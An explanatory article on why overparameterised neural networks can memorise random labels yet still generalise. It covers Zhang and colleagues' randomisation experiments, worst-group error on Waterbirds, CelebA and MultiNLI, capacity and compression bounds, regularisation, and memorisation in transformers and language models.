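# Memorisation and spurious correlations in overparameterised networks: the random-label and worst-group experiments

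## Training error, test error and groups: the background

An overparameterised neural network has more than enough adjustable parameters to fit every example in its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that such networks can fit even random labels, yet often predict well on new data when trained on genuine labels. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks that were accurate on average but wrong about many examples in small groups of the data, where a usually reliable cue pointed to the wrong label. These results leave open what a network has learned once it fits all its training data, and whether regularisation, which restrains the fitting, would lead it to learn something better.

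### Fitting and predicting

In supervised classification the training data are n pairs (x, y). The input x might be a photograph, and the label y comes from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". A classifier is a function that turns inputs into labels, and its behaviour depends on parameters θ (in a neural network, mostly the weights). Training adjusts θ to lower a loss ℓ, which measures how badly the classifier does on an example. The usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

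minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

This average weights every example equally, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight.

Error is the share of examples that the classifier labels wrongly, and it is a cruder measure than loss. With two possible labels, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 makes no error, but its loss on that example is 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.99 reduces the loss to 0.01. Training can therefore keep changing the parameters long after the training error reaches zero.

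Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of its 1,000 training images and 80 of 1,000 new ones. Its training error is 1%, its test error is 8%, and the difference of 7 percentage points is the generalisation gap, which Zhang and colleagues call "generalization error". A classifier interpolates the training data when its training error is zero or practically zero, and its generalisation gap is then its test error.

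A large network can easily interpolate its training data. One network trained by Zhang and colleagues had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. This ratio is only a rough guide to what a network can fit. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) instead define overparameterisation as increasing a model's size beyond the point where its training error reaches zero.

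Past that point, the training data no longer determine which solution is right. For example, every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1) passes through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), so if those are the training data, every value of c gives zero training error. But at x = 2, the curve with c = 0 predicts 2 and the curve with c = 5 predicts 12. An overparameterised network has far more free parameters than this, and its predictions on new data depend on which of the many fitted solutions the training procedure reaches.

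### Groups and worst-group error

A core feature is a part of the input that determines the label, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird. A spurious feature, such as the background, matches the label in most training examples without determining it. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature will often be right, but it can be wrong on inputs where that feature does not match the label.

In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that such correlations often come from selection, where some combinations of label and attribute get into a dataset far more often than others. Chance variation in a small sample can also produce them. The survey mentions networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays, which differed between hospitals, instead of on signs of the disease. Related work also goes by names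 such as shortcut learning and dataset bias.

To measure the problem, researchers sort the examples into groups. Each group holds all examples that share one label y and one value of the spurious attribute a, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. In a majority group the attribute agrees with the label, and in a minority group it does not. The generalisation gap can differ from group to group, which is why a small overall gap is compatible with a very large one somewhere. Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group:

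worst-group error = max over groups g of (error rate in g)

Worst-group accuracy is 100% minus this figure.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on the worst group when that group is small. The table below compares three invented classifiers on new images, with the groups in the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training group sizes. The first classifier uses only the background, the second uses mostly the background, and the third uses the bird but makes occasional mistakes.

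| Group | Images | Correct: background only | Correct: mostly background | Correct: bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 (100%) | 3,418 (97.7%) | 3,323 (95.0%) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 (0%) | 129 (70.1%) | 175 (95.1%) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 (0%) | 14 (25.0%) | 53 (94.6%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 (100%) | 994 (94.0%) | 1,004 (95.0%) |
| All images | 4,795 | 4,555 (95.0%) | 4,555 (95.0%) | 4,555 (95.0%) |

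All three classifiers label exactly 4,555 images correctly, but their worst-group accuracies are 0%, 25.0% and 94.6%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images, so a classifier could mislabel every one of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Most experiments on worst-group error use the same few datasets, one of which is Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection of images of 200 bird species, and pasting them onto scenes from another collection, Places. The label is waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land,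 has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

In the Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, half of each type of bird appears on each background. This leaves 642 test images of waterbirds on land, which makes accuracy in that group much easier to measure. But the background-only classifier in the table, which averages 95%, would score 50% on the raw test set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore average the group accuracies using the training proportions as weights. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are comparable only between papers that use the same weighting.

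CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. The training set has 162,770 images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. The groups are imbalanced in a different way from those in Waterbirds. Women without blond hair are the largest group, at 71,629, followed by 66,874 men without blond hair and 22,880 blond women. Gender alone is therefore a poor guide to hair colour, and a classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time. Gender is a useful shortcut only for men, 98% of whom are not blond. A classifier that got every woman right and called no man blond would reach 99.1% average accuracy on images in these proportions, with 0% on blond men. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% in that group has a standard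 error of almost 4 percentage points, and small differences between methods on CelebA are weak evidence that one is better.

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses often used these words to write contradictions, and 76% of the training hypotheses that contain one are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. The three labels and two attribute values form six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. In one of these, the premise gives the total cost of the postal service in 1988 as about $36, and the hypothesis is that the service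 cost citizens almost nothing in the late eighties.

Waterbirds and CelebA remain in wide use; *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) is a recent example. MultiNLI is more doubtful as a benchmark for spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tried to measure how much of each dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model by ERM and another with a loss that weights every group equally, then compared the likelihoods the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group. The logarithm of the ratio was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, which means the equal-weight model did better on both. For MultiNLI it was −0.15. MultiNLI also failed a check that datasets with similar scores should rank methods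 similarly. The score depends on equal weighting being an effective remedy, but Bell and colleagues got almost identical results with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the group doing worst. Low worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI is therefore weaker evidence of harm from a spurious correlation than the same figure on the two image datasets.

### Noisy labels, spurious rules and memorised exceptions

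A network that reaches zero training error on Waterbirds may have fitted some wrong labels, learned to classify birds by their background, and memorised the birds for which that rule fails. Discussions of memorisation often treat these as the same thing, although they differ in what the network has learned and in what it should have learned instead.

A noisy label is a wrong one, and random labels are the extreme case. Waterbirds may well contain some noisy labels. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a list of CUB species marked "land" or "water", which puts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee under water. All three are land birds, and the list correctly puts the Green-tailed Towhee under land. The three names contain "tern", and terns are on Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds, so a text search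 for "tern" is a plausible cause of the errors. *MaskTune* (2022) came with a corrected version of Waterbirds. If a photograph of an Eastern Towhee is labelled "waterbird", no sound rule about birds leads to that label, so a network can fit it only by using details of the photograph or by distorting what it has learned about other birds.

Relying on a spurious feature differs from memorisation because the network learns a general rule, such as "forest means landbird". This rule works on thousands of training images, and on new images where the bird matches its background. A network that follows it can classify landbirds in forests without memorising them, and removing any one of them from the training set would change almost nothing.

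The exceptions are the correctly labelled examples that break the rule, such as a mallard in a bamboo forest. A better rule, based on recognising the mallard itself, would classify this image and others like it correctly. A network that follows the background rule and still has zero training error must have fitted this image through some peculiarity that does not help it classify the next mallard in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues informally call this "memorizing" the minority points, meaning that the network fits them perfectly in training by using patterns that do not generalise.

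Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, give memorisation a measurable form. Their score for a training example is the probability that a network gives to the example's label after training with the example, minus the probability after training without it:

score(i) = p(yᵢ | xᵢ; trained on all data) − p(yᵢ | xᵢ; trained on all data except i)

If the mallard's label gets a probability of 0.98 when the image is in the training set and 0.10 when it is not, the score is 0.88, and the network's success on that image comes almost entirely from having been trained on it. Retraining a network once for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the score. A high score does not show why the network had to memorise the example. A mislabelled towhee and a correctly labelled mallard in a forest can both have high scores, and telling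 them apart requires knowing the true label.

Memorisation does not always do damage. Bayat and colleagues illustrate this with a small regression problem in which a single number determines the true target and the training targets contain random errors. Each input also includes extra random numbers, which a model can use to recognise individual examples. The researchers trained three models until each had a loss below one millionth, so all three fitted the errors. When the extra numbers were very small, the model learned the true relationship and used them only to fit the errors, so its predictions for nearby new inputs stayed accurate. When the extra numbers were ten times larger, the model relied on them, learned the true relationship only in part, and did not generalise well. With no extra numbers, the model had to bend its main curve through every erroneous target, and it predicted badly.

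### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is anything that steers training towards some solutions and away from others. Explicit regularisation is a deliberate restraint on fitting. Weight decay, or an L2 penalty, adds a term λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights then lower the loss only if they improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. Dropout switches off a random selection of a layer's outputs at each training step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training inputs, such as random crops of a photograph. Implicit regularisation comes from the training algorithm itself, which favours some fitted solutions over others without any added term or constraint. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the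 loss on a small batch of examples, and the solution it reaches depends on the starting weights and the steps it takes. Early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete, has features of both categories. Zhang and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues both class it as implicit because it leaves the loss unchanged, although the decision to stop is as deliberate as the choice of λ.

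## Fitting random labels, with and without regularisation

Zhang and colleagues borrowed the randomisation test from statistics, which compares a procedure's results on real data with its results on a copy that lacks the relationship of interest. They trained networks in the ordinary way on images with their true labels, and again on the same images with random labels. A network has no general pattern to learn from random labels, so its training accuracy on them shows how much it can memorise.

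### The six data conditions

The researchers used CIFAR10 and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR10, they compared the original data with five altered versions.

| Condition | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Original | Original |
| Partly corrupted labels | Original | Each one replaced, with probability p, by a class drawn at random |
| Random labels | Original | All drawn at random |
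| Shuffled pixels | Pixels rearranged in the same way in every training and test image | Original |
| Random pixels | Pixels rearranged differently in each image | Original |
| Gaussian noise | Random pixels with the mean and variance of the real images | Original |

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way keeps all the information but separates neighbouring pixels, which convolutional networks depend on. When each image is shuffled differently, little survives except its mix of colours. Gaussian noise has no relationship to the labels. A class drawn at random is sometimes the true one, so at p = 0.5 about 45% of the CIFAR10 labels are wrong, and about 10% of fully random labels are still right. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, which made the labels possible to memorise.

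The CIFAR10 experiments used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose structure does not encode how pixels are arranged. One MLP had a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other had three. The researchers also tried Inception without batch normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's outputs within each small batch of examples. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, using the same learning rate and schedule for random labels as for true labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent with all explicit regularisation switched off.

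| Network | Parameters | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

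With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so training on random labels did not help the networks classify new images. Inception also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, so its generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The network, images and training settings were the same in both cases.

ImageNet was a harder test because it has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes. Inception V3, a larger network, still fitted 95.20% of the random labels, or about 1.22 million. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, against 0.1% for guessing. The researchers had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and thought doing so might well bring the training accuracy to 100%.

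Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The loss barely moved at first, then fell quickly after several passes through the images. The networks also fitted the shuffled pixels, the random pixels and the noise. They fitted random pixels and noise faster than random labels on real images, perhaps because two photographs of cats look alike and are hard to assign to unrelated classes, whereas two noise images have little in common. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the comparison with newer convolutional networks. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, noise images again needed somewhat fewer passes than random labels when the dataset was large, but they also needed wider networks.

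The networks trained by Zhang and colleagues reached zero training error at every level of label corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. At intermediate levels, the networks must have learned what the correct labels had in common while also memorising the wrong ones.

### A two-layer network that fits any labels

The same paper contains a proof that fitting arbitrary labels takes few weights. For any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, and any choice of n outputs, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that maps each input to its output. The CIFAR10 networks received images of 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 2,352, and 102,352 weights are enough for all 50,000 images.

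The network consists of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It computes

c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(⟨a, z⟩ − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n

where ⟨a, z⟩ is a weighted sum of the d numbers in the input z. There are d weights in a, n thresholds b and n output weights w, which makes 2n + d.

The proof starts by choosing a so that every input gets a different value x = ⟨a, z⟩. This is always possible. Two inputs get the same value only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them, and a finite number of pairs cannot rule out every direction. Now number the inputs so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and place one threshold just below each value:

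b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ

The first input exceeds only the first threshold, so only the first unit responds to it. The second input activates the first two units, the third activates the first three, and so on. The requirement that the network output yᵢ for input i then gives these equations:

y₁ = w₁(x₁ − b₁)

y₂ = w₁(x₂ − b₁) + w₂(x₂ − b₂)

y₃ = w₁(x₃ − b₁) + w₂(x₃ − b₂) + w₃(x₃ − b₃)

and so on up to yₙ. Each equation introduces one new unknown, wᵢ, multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is greater than zero. The equations can therefore be solved one after another, whatever the labels are.

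In one example, the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the labels are 1, 0 and 1, a = 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first equation is 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third is 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−6) + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. This network has seven weights, which is 2 × 3 + 1.

The network fits the training labels perfectly, but its predictions for other inputs are arbitrary. For the new input 4, it outputs 7. If the middle label were 1 instead of 0, the output weights would become 2, −4 and 4, and the prediction for 4 would drop to 3.

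The theorem does not explain the experiments by itself. Its construction needs one hidden unit for each training example, or 50,000 for CIFAR10, while the MLPs had 512 units in each hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues also give a version with k layers, each of a width proportional to n/k, but both results establish only that weights that fit the labels exist. The experiments showed that stochastic gradient descent finds such weights in networks people use in practice.

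### Why capacity bounds become empty

Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a low training error guarantees a low test error. Its classical guarantees concern a whole class H of classifiers, such as all the functions that a network can compute with some setting of its weights. They have roughly this form, and hold with high probability for every classifier in the class:

test error ≤ training error + capacity of H + a small term

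Capacity measures how flexible a model class is. If the class is too inflexible to fit noise, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern.

One measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity, which is close to a random-label test in mathematical form. For two classes, written +1 and −1, toss a fair coin σᵢ for each training input to give it a random label of +1 or −1. Then find the classifier in H that agrees best with the coins, and average the result over all possible tosses:

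R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Each term in the sum is +1 if the classifier matches the coin and −1 if it does not. A class with one classifier scores 0, because that classifier matches half the coins on average. Suppose H contains two classifiers, "always +1" and "always −1", and there are two inputs. If the coins agree, one classifier matches both, and its terms average 1. If they differ, each classifier matches one coin, and its terms average 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the class scores 0.5. A class that can fit every pattern of coins scores 1, the maximum.

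For two classes the standard bound is

test error ≤ training error + R̂ₙ(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the training error is 0 and the complexity is 1, the bound puts the test error at no more than 100% plus a little, which is true of every classifier. The experiments used ten or a thousand classes, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for two, so the complexity of these networks must be close to 1.

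The bound can be informative for more restricted classes. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, consider linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most α, on inputs of length at most β. The complexity of this class is at most αβ/√n, where n is the number of examples. With αβ = 10 and 50,000 examples, this limit is 0.045, and it shrinks as n grows.

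The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points that are not in a row however they are labelled, but no set of four points has this property. Bounds based on VC dimension are useful only when there are many more training examples than the VC dimension. Fitting one random labelling of 50,000 images does not strictly prove that a network could fit all the others, but nothing about that labelling was special. If the network can fit them all, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, the size of the training set.

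Uniform stability describes the training algorithm instead of the class. An algorithm is stable to degree β if replacing any one training example, in any training set, changes the loss on any input by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β. Since the definition covers every possible training set, including those with random labels, β must be at least about 90 percentage points, the gap observed with random labels. The same β applies to the true labels, so the bound is too loose to be useful for them. Some weaker definitions of stability take the data into account. The weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself, and researchers have found it difficult to use.

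All three measures fail because none of them depends on whether the labels are true or random, so any bound built on them must also cover the worse case, random labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, summarise the result by saying that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new data.

The classical account cannot be defended by arguing that a network's nominal capacity is irrelevant because training reaches only a small part of it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the set of models that training can reach the network's effective capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if this set were simple, training error and test error would have to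 be close. Test error on random labels is unavoidably high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was practically zero.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the experiments do not contradict the theory, which consists of proved theorems. A guarantee that covers every possible data distribution requires low capacity. A high-capacity class can still do well on the distributions people care about, but the classical theory does not explain why. They add the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin's caveat that such experiments do not yet rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on margins (how decisively a classifier prefers the correct label).

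Compression shows how a bound can depend on what a network has learned. Suppose that K bits are enough to describe the trained network in a code fixed before training. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

All the labels can be recovered from the images and a network that fits them perfectly, so a description of the network must contain at least as much information as the labels. For 50,000 random labels from ten classes, that is 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits, which makes the square root at least 1.07. The bound therefore correctly gives no guarantee for the memorising network. True labels are more predictable, so a network that has learned them may have a much shorter description. With a description of 10,000 bits, the square root would be about 0.26, and the bound would be informative.

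Bounds of this kind now exist for very large models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used extreme compression to give the first language-model bounds that beat a trivial guarantee. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended them to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a data point instead of each document, so the bounds hold under milder compression that leaves the model able to write good text. A large number of parameters therefore does not by itself rule out a useful bound.

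### Switching the regularisers off

Regularisation was the traditional answer to excess capacity. Even if a class of models is too flexible as a whole, a penalty on large weights confines training to a simpler part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with and without regularisers to test whether this explains why networks predict well. If it does, removing the regularisers should ruin the networks' predictions, and keeping them should prevent the networks from fitting random labels.

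The first table gives test accuracy on CIFAR10 with true labels, in per cent. Every network had a training accuracy of at least 99.8%.

| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
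| MLP, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Random cropping, a form of data augmentation, added between 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points to test accuracy. The effect of weight decay ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.6. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 86% has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. The choice of network mattered far more, with Inception beating the better MLP by 33 points when neither used explicit regularisation.

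On ImageNet the regularisers made a much bigger difference. The table is for Inception V3, with true labels.

| Regularisers switched on | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 | 14.34 |
| Augmentation only | 92.33 | 72.95 | 19.38 |
| Weight decay only | 90.60 | 67.18 | 23.42 |
| None | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 |

Without any of the three regularisers, test accuracy fell by 18 points. Augmentation alone recovered 13 points and weight decay alone about 7. Augmentation differs from the other two because it supplies knowledge about the task, such as the fact that a cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Early stopping could have recovered a little more. Test accuracy peaked during training at 63.16% for the network with no explicit regulariser and at 72.57% for the one with weight decay, though these figures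 slightly overstate performance because the researchers chose the peaks using the test images.

The researchers also trained networks on random labels with regularisers switched on. With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and the larger MLP still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR10, and the smaller MLP reached 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. Inception reached 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, but for these runs the researchers slowed a decay schedule and trained for longer. Both figures are averages over the altered images seen during training.

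On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels with neither weight decay nor dropout, 91.18% with both, and 87.81% with weight decay alone. Weight decay alone therefore reduced the number of memorised labels by about 95,000, but still left a gap of almost 88 points between training and test accuracy.

### Is regularisation "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient"?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help a network do better on new data but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

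Whether explicit regularisation is necessary depends on the standard. Without dropout, weight decay or augmentation, a network reached 59.80% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes, about 600 times the rate for guessing, so it clearly learned a great deal that carries over to new images. On CIFAR10, the claim that regularisation is unnecessary holds even by a demanding standard, since Inception lost only 3.3 points without it. But the claim is about controlling generalisation error, by which the paper means the gap between training and test error, and on ImageNet that gap almost tripled when the regularisers were off. Keeping it below 20 points there required at least augmentation.

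"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" also argues that changing the network improves accuracy more than regularisation does. Its CIFAR10 results support this, but the ImageNet figures it cites do not. Those figures are for top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The original AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, scored 83.6%. Inception V3 scored 80.38% without regularisation and 93.92% with it. Regularisation therefore added 13.5 points to Inception V3's score, while the fully regularised Inception V3 was only 10.3 points better than AlexNet.

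No method can predict random labels on new images, so regularisation can keep the gap between training and test error small only by stopping the network from fitting those labels in training. A strong enough weight penalty would do that by pushing all the weights towards zero, but the network would then learn nothing from true labels either. Regularisation is therefore sufficient in a useful sense only if some setting stops the network from fitting random labels while still letting it learn from true ones. The default settings did not do this for Inception or the MLPs.

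AlexNet is an exception. With the same kind of weight decay and no cropping, it fitted the true labels perfectly and reached 77.36% test accuracy, but did not fit random labels. This might reflect a real limit on memorisation or a learning rate that did not suit the harder task, and the reported result, "failed to converge", does not distinguish between the two. In either case, it is safe to conclude that the usual amounts of weight decay, dropout and augmentation do not reliably prevent memorisation, though the experiments do not rule out an explicit regulariser that would.

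Weight decay may limit memorisation even less in large language models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) separates the influences that make a model memorise text from those that make it forget. Weight decay in the lower layers caused less forgetting as models grew, and in the largest models weight decay slightly favoured memorisation on average. These results are for passages of ordinary text, and the paper leaves noisy labels as an open question.

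With the explicit regularisers switched off, the networks were still constrained by their architecture and by stochastic gradient descent, which in linear models tends towards solutions with small weights. Inception also kept its batch normalisation, except in the version built without it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless thought that regularisers, explicit or implicit, were unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalise. They judged the preference for small weights to be only a very small part of the explanation.

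### What networks learn from random labels

Even when labels are random, a network can learn regularities in the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels, then continued training on 25,000 other images. In this setting, the network fitted the new images faster than one that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later training. The researchers therefore scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage, and an advantage remained.

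Part of the advantage comes from the first layer, which processes small patches of the image. Patches vary more in some directions than in others; overall brightness, for example, varies more than fine checkerboard patterns. The directions of greatest variation are the principal components of the data. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, training on random labels aligns the principal components of the first-layer weights with those of the data. Their argument relies on symmetry. The initial weights have no preferred direction and the random labels don't introduce one, so any preference must come from the data. They found the same alignment in networks trained on CIFAR10 with either real or random labels, presumably because a patch a few pixels wide contains almost no information about the image's content.

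With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, however, the second stage was slower than training from scratch. The later layers had specialised in the first set of images, and many of their ReLU units output zero for the new ones. Training on random labels first also lowered final test accuracy on real labels, even when it made the second stage faster.

These networks share some regularities, but they do not learn a common rule for new images. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each with different starting weights. All 20 came to agree on the training images. As training went on, they became more confident on unseen images but disagreed more. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both training and unseen images. If the random-label networks had copied the label of the most similar training image, by some shared standard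 of similarity, they would have agreed on new images too.

Attri and Guth also found that networks need to see each example fewer times before memorising it when the dataset is larger, even with random labels. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images closely followed the formula a + b/n. For random labels a was 34.7, and b was about 75,000 in all conditions. The formula gives roughly 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for all 50,000. They take this as evidence that networks do not memorise examples independently, but do not know the mechanism. The decline could partly reflect a fixed amount of training needed at the start, whatever the dataset size, because b/n passes over n images always total b presentations. But the decline also appeared for random labels when the batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset.

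### Random data and random rewards in language models

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested partly corrupted labels on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the networks on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with every digit of the answer wrong in 5% of them, and scored the first digit of the answer. After about 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had only seen wrong answers to them. It then began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end, it gave the wrong digit from training for almost all the corrupted sums, and the correct digit for almost all the clean sums and new sums.

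This model still performed addition after memorising wrong answers. When Du and colleagues read out its intermediate results on corrupted sums, the third of its four layers favoured the correct digit about half the time, and the wrong digit became dominant only in the last layer. In a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", they erased the model's internal record of who the mentor was. This also damaged its recall of memorised wrong answers, which in principle do not require knowing the mentor. At this low level of noise, the memorised exceptions depended on the general rule and did little harm to it. Du and colleagues expect the rule to break down eventually as the noise increases, in line with the original experiments.

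Fully random text makes it possible to measure memorisation in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A model with no knowledge of a sequence needs 704 bits on average to encode it, and any saving must come from memory:

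memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the sequence)

Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 35,600 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

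The 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels in the original experiment contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter of the small Inception network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates that small transformers have a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, as opposed to random text. The architectures differ too much for an exact comparison, but Inception probably had much more capacity than the labels required.

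Pretrained language models can also fit random data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) froze existing models and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. With an adapter of about 550,000 weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, memorised 98% of the information in 800 random sequences and 54% of that in 3,200. On a much smaller model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. The savings on 1,024 sequences left out of training stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence, which corresponds to the chance-level test accuracy of the image networks. Pretraining did not help the adapters store random data. Adapters on a frozen network with random weights stored slightly more, once training could also adjust the scale of the network's outputs.

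*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained to memorise random binary sequences need fewer presentations to memorise new ones. Similarly, training on random labels sped up later training in image networks. Larger transformers also need fewer presentations, and sufficiently large ones can memorise a sequence after seeing it once.

Random feedback can improve accuracy in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, describes experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Training with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random labels had never improved an image network's test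 accuracy like this. The random rewards contained no information that could explain the gain, so most of the improvement under correct rewards may not have depended on their being correct either.

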